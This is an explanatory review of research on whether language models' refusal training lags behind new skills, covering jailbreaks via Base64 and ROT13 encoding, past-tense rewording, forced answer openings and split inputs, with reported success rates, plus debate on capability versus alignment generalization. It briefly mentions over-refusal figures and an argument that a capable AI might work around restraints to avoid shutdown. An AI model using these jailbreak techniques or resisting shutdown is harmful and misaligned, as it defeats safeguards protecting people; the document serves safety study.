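# Does safety behavior lag behind new capabilities as AI models scale and train?

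## What would it mean for safety to lag behind a capability?

Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to continue passages from an enormous body of text. The models learn most of their abilities at this stage, including grammar, facts, some programming and many less common skills. Training to refuse harmful requests mostly comes later, and it may not cover everything the model has learned. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) showed one consequence by getting GPT-4 to answer harmful requests written in Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits.

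The idea of a safety lag generalizes from cases like this one. It holds that when a model learns a new skill, there is a period when it can at least partly use the skill but its refusal training does not yet cover requests made through it. If so, a model that has partly learned a skill is more dangerous, in that one respect, than the same model before or after. Testing this takes care, because a model that cannot use the skill and a model that refuses properly can get nearly the same scores.

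### Where skills and refusals come from

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its output improves by some measure. In pretraining, the measure is how well the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a typical case in unusual detail in *Olmo 3*, since they released the data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The result is a base model, which can continue a text in many styles and languages but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

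Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations. Preference tuning may follow, in which training pushes the model toward the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, the model works in a sandbox, with a search engine or with a simulated user, and a verifier scores the result.

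Developers often mix safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests and follow stated values, into other training stages, for instance by including harmful requests paired with refusals. Safety examples can be a small share of the data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the Olmo 3 recipe with 2.1 million instruction-tuning examples, of which 10,957, or about one in 190, came from a safety dataset called CoCoNot. Post-training as a whole is also short compared with base training. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took about 47 days of base training and about 9 days of post-training.

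The order of training stages matters to whether safety lags behind a capability, and developers now teach some skills earlier. The K2 Team included records of agents using tools in the middle of training instead of saving them for post-training. A model can therefore start learning to act through tools long before the last round of training, which might teach it when not to act.

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, which researchers can test like a finished model. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints for six models, so outsiders can now look for a lag during training instead of guessing at it from the final model.

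### Three quantities

Take a single skill, such as reading one encoding, and a set of requests made through it. Let C be the chance that the model can follow a harmless request made this way. Let S be the chance that it refuses a harmful one, given that it has understood it. If the model answers whatever it understands and does not refuse, the unsafe-response rate U, the share of harmful requests that get an on-topic, compliant answer, is

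U = C × (1 − S)

The numbers below are invented. They describe three successive versions of a model that acquires a skill first and the matching refusals later.

| Version (invented) | C | S | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Late | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

U rises and then falls. The early version is harmless because it understands almost nothing, and the late one because it refuses almost everything harmful. U rose between the early and middle versions even though S doubled, because C grew twelvefold. To keep U at 0.04, the share of understood requests that the model fails to refuse would also have had to shrink twelvefold, from 0.80 to about 0.07, which would have required an S of about 0.93. In general, U rises whenever C grows by a larger factor than (1 − S) shrinks.

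A hump is one possible outcome. If S had stayed at 0.40, U would have kept rising to 0.57 in the late version, and the lag would not have ended. If S had been 0.95 from the start, U would still have risen from 0.0025 to 0.05, but this should not be called a lag because it would have happened only because the model understood more. The lag window is the period in which the skill works but refusal through the skill does not. Its start and end depend on the chosen cut-offs.

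A model that refuses few harmful requests made through a skill may also refuse poorly everywhere else. The safety gap accounts for this. It is the refusal rate in plain English chat minus the refusal rate for the same requests made through the skill. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tülu-3-8B, a small open model, refused 95% of harmful requests in plain text and 44% of them in a decorative alphabet that it could read well. Its safety gap was therefore 51 percentage points.

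The equation has two weaknesses. It assumes that a model understands harmful requests as often as harmless ones, and S is hard to estimate where the hump begins. A model with C at 0.05 will understand only about five in a hundred harmful requests, which leaves very few answers for computing a refusal rate.

### Four scales on which to look for a lag

The three invented versions could stand for models of different sizes, models released on different dates, checkpoints from one training run, or one model facing easier and harder inputs. Researchers have looked for a lag in all four kinds of comparison, and a result from one does not necessarily apply to another.

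Comparing sizes works best when little else changes. Four of the K2-Horizon models, from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, were pretrained on the same 22 trillion tokens of text, but their post-training differs because the K2 Team adjusted the recipe to what each size could handle. A difference in C between two sizes is therefore fairly easy to interpret, while a difference in S might come from the size or the recipe.

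Comparing models by release date confounds far more factors. A newer model usually has different training data and safety training, and sometimes outside filters. Its developer may also have trained it against the attack that a researcher wants to repeat. Even a single model can change while keeping its name, so Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt collected their data for each model within six days. The well-known comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on encoded requests is of this kind.

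Comparing checkpoints from a single training run comes closest to observing a lag directly. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports unsafe-response rates for twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints. On one benchmark, the rate was 39.0% for the base model and 3.9% at the end of the Instruct branch. But some delay across these stages is built in, because developers schedule most refusal training after pretraining. The informative test is whether, once post-training is under way, refusal of harmful requests that involve a particular skill catches up with refusal in plain chat.

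Researchers can look for a lag in a single model by varying the difficulty of its inputs. They order inputs from easy to hard, for example from English to languages with less and less text on the web, and treat falling comprehension as a stand-in for a less skilled model. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) provide data of this kind in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. They gave models a harmful request with a web address and the option to fetch the page, then graded the answers that followed. For four closed-weight models (whose parameters are not public), 46.5% of answers after a fetch were harmful in English, 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi, and 60.7% in four lower-resource languages.

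That looks like the hump, but it depends on the denominator. The same models fetched the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 70.9% in the lower-resource languages. Multiplying the two rates model by model gives harmful answers to roughly 18%, 29% and 43% of all requests, which is a steady rise rather than a hump. A fixed model also doesn't change over time, so even a clear hump on this scale would only suggest what an earlier or smaller model might have done.

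### How a result can mislead

Models that do not understand a request tend to look safe. Zhang and colleagues found a pure case in Mistral-7B, which could not read the decorative alphabet at all and refused 100% of the harmful requests written in it. It also refused 100% of the harmless ones. In plain text the same model refused only 38% of harmful requests, so its safety gap comes out at minus 62 points, as if an unreadable alphabet had made it safer. The refusal rate that a researcher observes is really a mixture,

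C × S + (1 − C) × r

where r is the share of requests the model declines without having understood them. For Mistral C was 0 and r was 1, and the experiment revealed nothing whatever about S.

Most cases are less clear-cut. Nawal and colleagues audited non-harmful answers from four small models that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi, and classed 40.0% as genuine refusals. Another 51.5% were either excuses about language difficulty or text that did not do the task. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that reason over several images, where those that understood the prompt better gave harmful output more often.

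The obvious remedy is to measure understanding separately. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) uses one automated grader for refusal and another for whether the model understood the instruction. Testing harmless requests that require the same skill is simpler still, and it can also show that a model is refusing the format rather than the content. Llama-3.1-8B could decode most text written in look-alike letters, yet Zhang and colleagues saw it refuse 99% of both harmful and harmless requests in that form. C is high for that model if measured by decoding, but about 0.01 if measured by following harmless requests. The unsafe-response rate is tiny either way, but the model cannot yet tell harmful requests from harmless ones in that format, which matters to a developer who wants it to be useful there.

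*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) warns about the obvious fix of discarding every request that the model failed to understand. A separate check recovered the full request from 70.4% of the test prompts. Because translation affects which prompts pass such a check, keeping only those prompts means comparing different sets of requests. The paper therefore uses this comparison only to see whether the main result holds up.

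The opposite mistake is to score a garbled answer as compliance. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt counted any on-topic reply as a safety failure, regardless of its quality, which is reasonable when the question is whether refusal broke down. Automated graders can make much larger errors. Zhang and colleagues tried a grader meant to detect successful attacks, but it wrongly flagged 61 to 70% of the answers to harmless plain-text requests. They therefore reported refusals instead of attack success rates. Tülu-3-8B did not refuse 56% of requests in the decorative alphabet, but that doesn't mean 56% of its answers were harmful.

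Both mistakes distort the results most where C is low, at the start of the supposed hump. In the invented series, a grader that marks a third of the replies to misunderstood requests as compliant increases U from 0.04 to 0.36 for the early version, from 0.36 to 0.49 for the middle one, and from 0.05 to 0.06 for the late one. The ninefold rise from the early version to the middle one becomes a rise of about a third. A grader that makes the opposite mistake, counting everything short of compliance as a refusal, gives the early version a refusal rate of 96% and the late version 95%.

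### Whether skills arrive suddenly

A developer who wanted to prepare for a lag window would need to know when C will rise. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples in which performance stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. Three-digit addition, for instance, appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, but in LaMDA, another model family, only at 68 billion. Nobody could have predicted such a jump by extending the curve from the smaller models.

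In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came largely from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the scorer gives credit only when all L digits are right, accuracy is roughly p to the power L. Three models with p of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 would then have accuracies of 0.03, 0.33 and 0.77 on five-digit answers, which looks like a breakthrough, while their expected number of wrong digits would be 2.5, 1.0 and 0.25, which looks more like steady progress. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same GPT-3 outputs with this sort of count, the jumps in arithmetic smoothed out. They also found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks.

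Wei, Tay and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They acknowledged that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, but pointed out that sharp jumps also appear in classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues would answer that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same model many times, varying the random seed that sets its starting parameters. They found that near a threshold some runs learn a skill and others fail, with few in between. The two clusters remained visible under continuous metrics, but the fraction of runs that succeeded changed smoothly with model size.

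Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, saw the same thing over the course of training. They examined ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small research models. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a training step that varied by seed. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never learned it.

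The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, and that it remains open which jumps in behavior reflect a real change in the model's internal workings. That seems a fair reading of the evidence.

Both sides' points bear on lag windows, and the metric argument applies directly to C. If a model decodes each word of a twenty-word request correctly 90% of the time, it decodes the whole request perfectly only 12% of the time, but it will often understand the gist even with two words missing. A researcher who requires perfect decoding would put C at 0.12 and conclude that the window opened later than it did.

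The results on random seeds mean that an average across training runs may not describe any single model. If half of all runs acquire a skill fully and the other half don't acquire it at all, the mean C is 0.5, but no model has a C of 0.5. With S at 0.40, the models with the skill would have an unsafe-response rate of 0.60, and the rest would have a rate of zero. A developer who trains one large model gets only one of these outcomes, and tests on smaller models can at best estimate how likely each one is.

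New capabilities can sometimes be forecast. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method that fine-tunes small models on a task and uses the results to predict whether the skill will have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much compute. But in nearly all the demonstrations that a model's internals give early warning of a new ability, researchers went back over saved checkpoints after they knew what had emerged. Predicting C would also give only the date at which a window opens. The date it closes depends on S, and so partly on when developers train refusals for the new skill.

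## Why might a skill spread further than the training to refuse?

### Broad pretraining, narrow refusal training

*Jailbroken* argues that a skill can spread further because pretraining data is much larger and more varied than safety training data. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt call it "mismatched generalization" when safety training does not extend to inputs that the model's skills cover.

A large model probably learns to read Base64 during pretraining. Instruction tuning then teaches it to do what a request asks, and this carries over to requests encoded in Base64. Refusal training probably contains no encoded requests, because Base64 is such an unnatural way to write. Refusal does not carry over to them, so the model answers a harmful encoded request like any other. Unusual output formats and long runs of unrelated instructions can have the same effect.

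This explanation is only probable because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data private, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm it only indirectly. The breadth of pretraining also doesn't explain why instruction tuning carries over to Base64 when refusal training doesn't, since both are narrow and consist mostly of ordinary text.

One possible reason is that refusals can be a very small share of the instruction-tuning data. Another is that models answer by default, because in most text an answer follows a question. A model that can read an encoded question but misses the cue to refuse will therefore answer it.

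### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues also describe failures caused by conflicting training goals rather than by gaps in coverage. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. In one test, the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its answer with words that rarely precede a refusal. Training rewards a model for following harmless instructions about wording, and once it has written such an opening, its training to predict text makes a refusal unlikely. The test used 32 harmful requests in plain English, the form that refusal training covers best. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 22% of them under this instruction, but to only 6% when told to begin with a neutral greeting.

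Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to what training optimizes. The reinforcement learning behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, maximizes roughly

reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (success at predicting pretraining text)

where β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. The reward can favor refusing, but the other two terms hold the model close to what it would have written anyway. Making the model larger does not remove that trade-off.

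The distinction matters because mismatched generalization predicts a gap in safety that opens when a model acquires a new skill. Competing objectives predict failures on plain English requests too, and these would last as long as developers reward models for anything besides safety.

A single failure can involve both. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 11 of 32 requests (34%) when the request was encoded in Base64 and the prompt also asked for an answer in Base64. It gave three (9%) when only the request was encoded, two (6%) when only the answer was, and one (3%) when neither was. If the two effects simply added up, the combination would have produced about 12%. Encoding the request makes it unlike the refusal examples. Encoding the answer seems to work more like the required opening, because the first words a model writes influence whether it goes on to refuse.

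### Changes of form that need no new skill

Refusal can fail after a simple change of grammar, not only when a request requires an exotic skill such as reading Base64. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each one as a question about the past. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1% of the direct requests and to 57% of the rewritten ones on the first attempt. With twenty rewrites of each request, at least one got an unsafe answer for 88 of the 100.

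The first-attempt figure is the one to compare with other safety gaps. GPT-4o can read the past tense, so C is close to 1. If every answer the grader passed was a refusal, the gap is about 56 percentage points.

If every request had had the same 57% chance of success on each attempt, nearly all would have succeeded within twenty attempts, but twelve never got an unsafe answer. The model therefore refused some past-tense requests reliably and others almost never. It refused more often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content than for malware and fraud. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the first three categories contain more telltale words.

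These results are for models from 2024 or earlier, and they depend on the grader. GPT-4o's figure of 88% would be 65% or 73% under two other graders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figure rose from 0% to 53% under the GPT-4 grader, but from 0% to 25% under the grader based on Llama-3 70B.

The rewriting also turned commands into questions, so part of the effect may come from that change rather than from the tense. A parallel test with questions about the future partly controls for this. It produced unsafe answers for 61% of requests to GPT-4o over twenty attempts, but for only 5% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The past tense itself therefore mattered a great deal for Claude and rather less for GPT-4o. *Mood Matters* (2026) extends this design by rewriting the same 100 requests, along with 100 harmless ones, in seven versions that vary mood (such as command or question), tense and voice.

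Asking how people once did something is also a slightly different request from asking how to do it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations for why past-tense requests get harmful answers more often than future-tense ones. Refusal data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat history as more benign. *PAST2HARM* (2026) attributes the difference to the data, arguing that safety examples are mostly in the present tense. But OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, provide some evidence for the other explanation. Summaries of their reasoning show that the models recognized a past-tense request might be harmful, but often answered anyway because it was about history. According to the GPT-4 grader, o1-preview gave an unsafe answer to 78% of requests within twenty attempts, though many answers were too general to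 help an attacker much.

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* controls for meaning more tightly. Its standard is that if a model responds safely to a request in one form, it should also respond safely to an equivalent request in another. The experiments gave models the same instructions in one message or across several, and in one image of text or several. In each comparison, the two versions required nearly the same skills.

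Splitting the text over several messages raised the average success rate of attacks only slightly, from 21.0% to 24.1%, but it changed which attacks succeeded. Half of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus worked in only one arrangement, 41.7% only when split and 8.3% only in one message. The difference was larger for images. Attacks succeeded 16.4% of the time with one image and 28.4% with several, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was slightly more vulnerable to the single image.

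The paper's proposed defense also helps explain why the attacks worked. GPT-4o first restated the input as a plain English instruction, and the system then checked whether GPT-4o would refuse the restatement. On two kinds of multi-image attack, this reduced the success rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. So in most of the attacks that had succeeded, GPT-4o could understand the request in the images and would refuse it in plain English, but didn't refuse it in its original form.

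### Is "lag" the right word?

A gap of fifty points is not enough to show that a model learned a skill before it learned to refuse harmful requests that use it, because a gap that size can appear in a skill the model has had all along. GPT-4o had not recently learned the past tense, yet its gap there was about as large as Tülu-3-8B's in the decorative alphabet. The models and graders differ, so the closeness of the two numbers means little.

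*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes refusing specific wordings from avoiding harm however a request is worded, and treats changes of tense, language and encoding as examples of the same weakness. If that is right, mismatched generalization depends mostly on which requests the refusal examples cover, and new skills are just one way to make requests they don't cover.

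But refusal can also spread beyond its training examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of fifty harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on fifty other requests. When these refusals made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, unsafe answers over twenty attempts fell from 74% to zero. Past-tense refusal spread easily to new requests, even though present-tense refusal had not spread to the past tense. The paper also cites evidence that preference training carries over between languages, which differ on the surface far more than tenses do.

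Refusal can also spread too far, so "patchy" describes its spread better than "narrow". The 5% mixture raised refusals of borderline but harmless requests from 3% to 22%, and a 30% mixture raised them to 61%. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Claude Sonnet refused 69% of harmless requests in unusual image formats, possibly because ciphers and similar formats are more common in safety data than in pretraining.

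To show that safety lags behind capability, researchers would need to find a gap that is wider for a newly acquired skill than for a familiar change in a request's form, and that shrinks with later training. There is better evidence that safety lags behind the discovery of attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reused adversarial strings that other researchers had optimized against Vicuna, an older open model. As judged by Llama-3 70B, the strings worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o, while past-tense questions worked on 65% of requests to GPT-4o. A natural reading is that OpenAI had dealt with the attack it knew about. If so, developers close a gap some time after somebody notices it, regardless of how old the skill is.

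### Do capabilities generalize further than alignment?

Some AI safety researchers expect this kind of gap in general. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that capabilities generalize further than alignment, which here means having the goals and restraints that the developers intended. Soares expects some future AI to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them, and its good behavior to fail at the same point, which he calls a "sharp left turn".

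Of the argument's several premises, the best supported is that many different kinds of training push a model toward the same general skills. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a developer who means to train a model on weather data but loads the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake. The training still adds to the model's knowledge. Errors in a skill also tend to get corrected. A false rule about logarithms will make a model get a bridge simulation wrong, which may lead it to look for the error, but a learned habit of flattering people causes no such failure.

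The way training corrects errors explains why a skill would spread further than refusal, which the breadth of pretraining does not. A model that misreads Base64 makes bad predictions, and training on any text containing Base64 will tend to correct it. If a model reads Base64 correctly and helps with something harmful, training corrects it only if a developer thought to include such a case.

Soares also holds that no comparable force pulls a model's goals toward the ones its developers want, which is the premise opponents reject. Another premise is that a capable system will have reasons to work around its restraints, for instance because it can achieve little once someone shuts it down. Refusal failures are no evidence for this, because a model that answers a question about the past isn't evading anything.

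Soares's main analogy is evolution. It shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet they invented condoms. Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, finds evolution too unlike AI training to support detailed conclusions. Byrnes instead imagines a designer who gives early humans their drives, tests them in prehistoric Africa, and returns after 100,000 years to find ice cream and video games. The designer would be surprised, but was away the whole time, whereas AI developers can watch their models and retrain them. Other writers doubt that humans have departed from what evolution selected for, since most people still want children.

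Soares also wrote that a language model's ability to answer moral questions well is not much evidence either way. That makes it hard for tests on current models to count against the theory, so those models' failures to refuse shouldn't count for much in its favor either.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Developers often build reward models, which score a model's answers during training, by adding a small component to a language model. This suggests that judging text is easy once the language model has learned to represent it. People also write about their values constantly, so a model should learn to understand those values in pretraining with almost no extra effort. The argument is persuasive for plain English, but it is less clear that the small component will correctly score text in a form that its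 own training examples lacked.

Millidge adds that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one, as with mathematical proofs. But many harmful requests ask for information the model learned in pretraining, and repeating it is closer to recall than to finding a proof. A checker must also be able to read the request, and Wei and colleagues point out that a filter that cannot decode Base64 will miss a harmful request written in it.

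Millidge also argues that a system unsure about an outcome can assume the worst. A model that refused every unfamiliar kind of input would have no lag window, but it would also be useless for those inputs. The 61% over-refusal rate above gives some idea of how much usefulness would be lost.

Millidge's remaining premises are that adults seldom mistake bad outcomes for good ones and that children know what they want long before they can get it. The first is doubtful, since people judge the same outcome differently depending on the wording. The second seems true, but young children often don't want what their parents want.

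Much of the disagreement is about whether a model's judgment controls its behavior. Byrnes gives the example of a person who has no idea how to make a super-plague and is firmly against making one. A model with an equally robust aversion to harm would apply it to every new skill, so its safety behavior would not lag. Millidge's evidence shows that models can judge harm, but Millidge admits to not fully understanding how training instills values. The o1 summaries and GPT-4o's restatements both suggest that the models had this judgment available but that it did not determine their answers.

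Neither theory predicts that the gap will close by itself. Soares's theory implies that it will stay open until developers find a way to close it, while Millidge's implies that it should be small from the beginning.

### Refusal failures as goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model learns a goal that fits its training examples but differs from the intended one elsewhere. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* applies the idea to refusal. No human grader rewarded a model for a nerve-agent recipe, so the training signal favored the intended behavior. The models can apparently tell that such requests are harmful. The rule against helping people do obvious, serious harm is simple and common in pretraining text, and companies have spent years reinforcing it. Models still break it when someone changes the language, tense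 or file format of a request. The essay concludes that the models learned narrow cues that produce the right refusals in training, and that this is evidence against the idea that models will absorb human values more or less automatically.

One commenter on the essay argued that a language model can play many characters, and that a role-play prompt replaces the well-behaved assistant with a different character without changing the assistant's values. The author replied that users need the whole system to be safe, so training must also make the assistant character dominant and stable. The objection does little to explain past-tense jailbreaks, because a question about history doesn't ask the model to play a character.

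Another objection was that a model may be gullible rather than misaligned if it falls for a prompt describing invented circumstances in which answering would be right. This fits some past-tense failures, where a historian might plausibly have asked the question, but it fits Base64 failures poorly, since encoding a request gives no reason to grant it. A third commenter thought the failures show that alignment is imperfect, not absent, which leaves open how good it needs to be.

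Misgeneralization seems a fair description of the behavior, but saying that the model learned the wrong goal adds less than it appears to. The goal that best fits the failures is to answer a question unless it resembles the ones the model was trained to refuse. A model with that goal is hard to distinguish from one that has the right rule but fails to apply it to requests in unfamiliar forms.

If a model has learned the right rule, further training on refusal examples in enough different forms should eventually lead it to refuse in a form that no example covered, whereas a model that relies on a list of cues would need new examples for each form. The past-tense fine-tuning experiment does not show which explanation is right, because its test requests were new but in the same tense as the training examples. Testing the same fine-tuned model on requests that are encoded or split across several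 messages would be more informative.

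## Did models learn to read encoded requests before they learned to refuse them?

Encodings are convenient for looking for a lag window because a researcher can check exactly whether a model has read the text. Base64 and ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, both have a record running from 2023 to 2026.

### The 2023 experiment

In the spring of 2023, Wei and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests. Half were the examples OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4, and the researchers adapted the other half from Anthropic's adversarial testing. Developers had used such examples to guide their safety training, so these requests should have been easy for the models to refuse.

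The researchers labelled each reply by hand as unsafe, refused or unclear. "Unclear" covered replies that missed the request, such as a list of font websites in answer to a ROT13 question about unlicensed guns. They also asked each model one harmless question in each format, to which the answer was "unicorn".

| Format | Model | Unsafe | Refused | Unclear | Harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
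| Base64 request and answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% | failed |
| | GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% | answered |
| | Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% | failed |
| Base64 request only | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 53% | 47% | failed |
| | GPT-4 | 9% | 88% | 3% | answered |
| | Claude v1.3 | 0% | 97% | 3% | answered |
| ROT13 request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6% | 19% | 75% | failed |
| | GPT-4 | 16% | 22% | 62% | answered |
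| | Claude v1.3 | 3% | 6% | 91% | failed |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each gave one unsafe answer when the requests and answers were in plain English. When both were encoded in Base64, only GPT-4 became less safe. Wei and colleagues concluded that some vulnerabilities appear only once a model is large enough to understand the input.

The two models also differed in their safety training, but that difference should have made GPT-4 safer in Base64 too. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also resisted role-play prompts better. It is therefore hard to explain why GPT-4 complied more often in Base64 without its ability to read the encoding. The comparison can't measure how large that ability's effect was, because a model with GPT-4's grasp of Base64 and GPT-3.5's safety training might have complied even more often.

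The safety gap was much smaller when only the request was in Base64. GPT-4 refused 88% of those requests and 94% of the plain ones, a gap of 6 points, and Claude's gap was 3 points. When the answer also had to be in Base64, the gaps were 28 points for GPT-4 and 44 for Claude. So by the time of this experiment, the models had mostly learned to refuse Base64 requests, as long as the answer was to be in plain text.

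GPT-3.5 Turbo's 91% rate of unclear responses partly reflects trouble writing Base64, because the model was unclear just as often when the request was in plain English and only the answer had to be in Base64. When given a Base64 request and told to answer normally, it refused 53% of the time but failed the harmless question, which suggests that many of those refusals didn't come from reading the request. A single harmless question is also a weak test of whether a model can handle a format. Claude failed it in the same format in which it gave unsafe answers to 12 harmful requests.

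### ROT13 as a prediction

ROT13 was almost as hard for GPT-4 to read as Base64 had been for its predecessor, and 20 of GPT-4's 32 replies were unclear. Of the other 12, five (42%) were unsafe, compared with 3 of 31 (about 10%) when only the request was in Base64. A lag would produce this pattern, with refusal weakest in encodings the model has only begun to read. But 12 replies is a very small sample, and the prompts for the two encodings were worded differently.

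Tests on harmless text confirm that GPT-4 had partly learned to decode letter-shift ciphers. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-3.5 decoded ROT13 with 21% accuracy and scored zero on every other shift. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three shifts most common on the web, including ROT13, and under 3% on the rest. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that GPT-4's accuracy rose from zero on most shifts to an average of 32% when its prompt laid out the decoding procedure and it worked step by step.

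Wei and colleagues predicted that GPT-5 might be able to follow instructions in ROT13, and that each such advance would give developers more to defend. GPT-4o could already follow ROT13 instructions before GPT-5 was released.

### A second measurement in 2024

*When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured decoding and unsafe answers separately. The researchers took 50 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection and added a leading sentence to each, meant to nudge the model toward answering. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the replies were safe. The column for no encoding gives the unsafe-response rate with the leading sentence alone.

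| Model | No encoding: unsafe | Base64: decoded | Base64: unsafe | ROT13: decoded | ROT13: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% | 10% | 98% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 86% | 46% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48% | 78% | 44% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 6% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash show the same contrast on ROT13 that appeared in 2023. Gemini could not read the cipher and gave almost no unsafe answers. GPT-4o read nearly everything and gave unsafe answers to 12 of the 50 requests, compared with none when the requests were not encoded. GPT-4o also gave seven more unsafe answers on ROT13 than on Base64, though it read both equally well. A lag would also predict this difference, since models had been reading Base64 for longer, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

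Gemini still failed to refuse many Base64 requests in 2024. If it understood only the 86% of requests that it decoded, its refusal rate for those (S in the earlier equation) was about 0.47, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o. Google and OpenAI had both known about Base64 for at least a year, since the 2023 results were public, so how long models have had a skill doesn't determine how reliably they refuse harmful requests that rely on it.

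The Llama results show that an unsafe-response rate can be misleading without a baseline. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 66% of the unencoded requests, and Llama-3.1-70B to 48%. The 70B model's rate changed little with Base64, to 44%, so that figure is not evidence of a gap. The 8B model gave fewer unsafe answers when the requests were encoded because it couldn't read them.

Llama-3.1-70B also gave unsafe answers to 28% of ROT13 requests, though it decoded none of them. Handa and colleagues think that models can infer a request from fragments, and some replies they read by hand support this. The leading sentence may also have given the topic away, or the judge may have marked some safe replies as unsafe. GPT-4o's 24% may therefore include replies to requests it did not decode.

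### Did refusal catch up?

Handa and colleagues found that common encodings succeeded less often than in earlier reports, and took this as a sign that developers had added them to safety training. The headline figures seem to support this interpretation. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 34% of Base64 requests in 2023, and GPT-4o to 10% in 2024.

But the 34% is for requests whose answers also had to be in Base64, whereas Handa and colleagues describe encoding only the requests. The more comparable figure for GPT-4 is 9%, or 3 unsafe answers in 32. GPT-4o's 5 in 50 is no improvement on that, and the two experiments used different requests and judges. OpenAI may well have trained GPT-4o on encoded requests, but this comparison doesn't show that it did.

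Comparing several ciphers on one model gives better evidence that refusal spreads unevenly. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models to decrypt text in nine schemes, with a worked example of each. The schemes included Morse code and the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by three, but not Base64. On harmless text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 0.96 and 0.99 out of 1 on Caesar, Morse and Atbash, which reverses the alphabet. GPT-4o did nearly as well on the first two but scored 0.39 on Atbash. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large never scored above 0.26 on any scheme.

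Maskey and colleagues conclude that models can decrypt only schemes that occur in their pretraining data. All five models failed at the Bacon cipher, which is simple but rare. But the cipher also makes a text nearly eight times as long in tokens, so rarity may not be the only reason they failed. If the conclusion is roughly right, developers could list in advance most of the encodings a new model will be able to read and include them in its refusal training.

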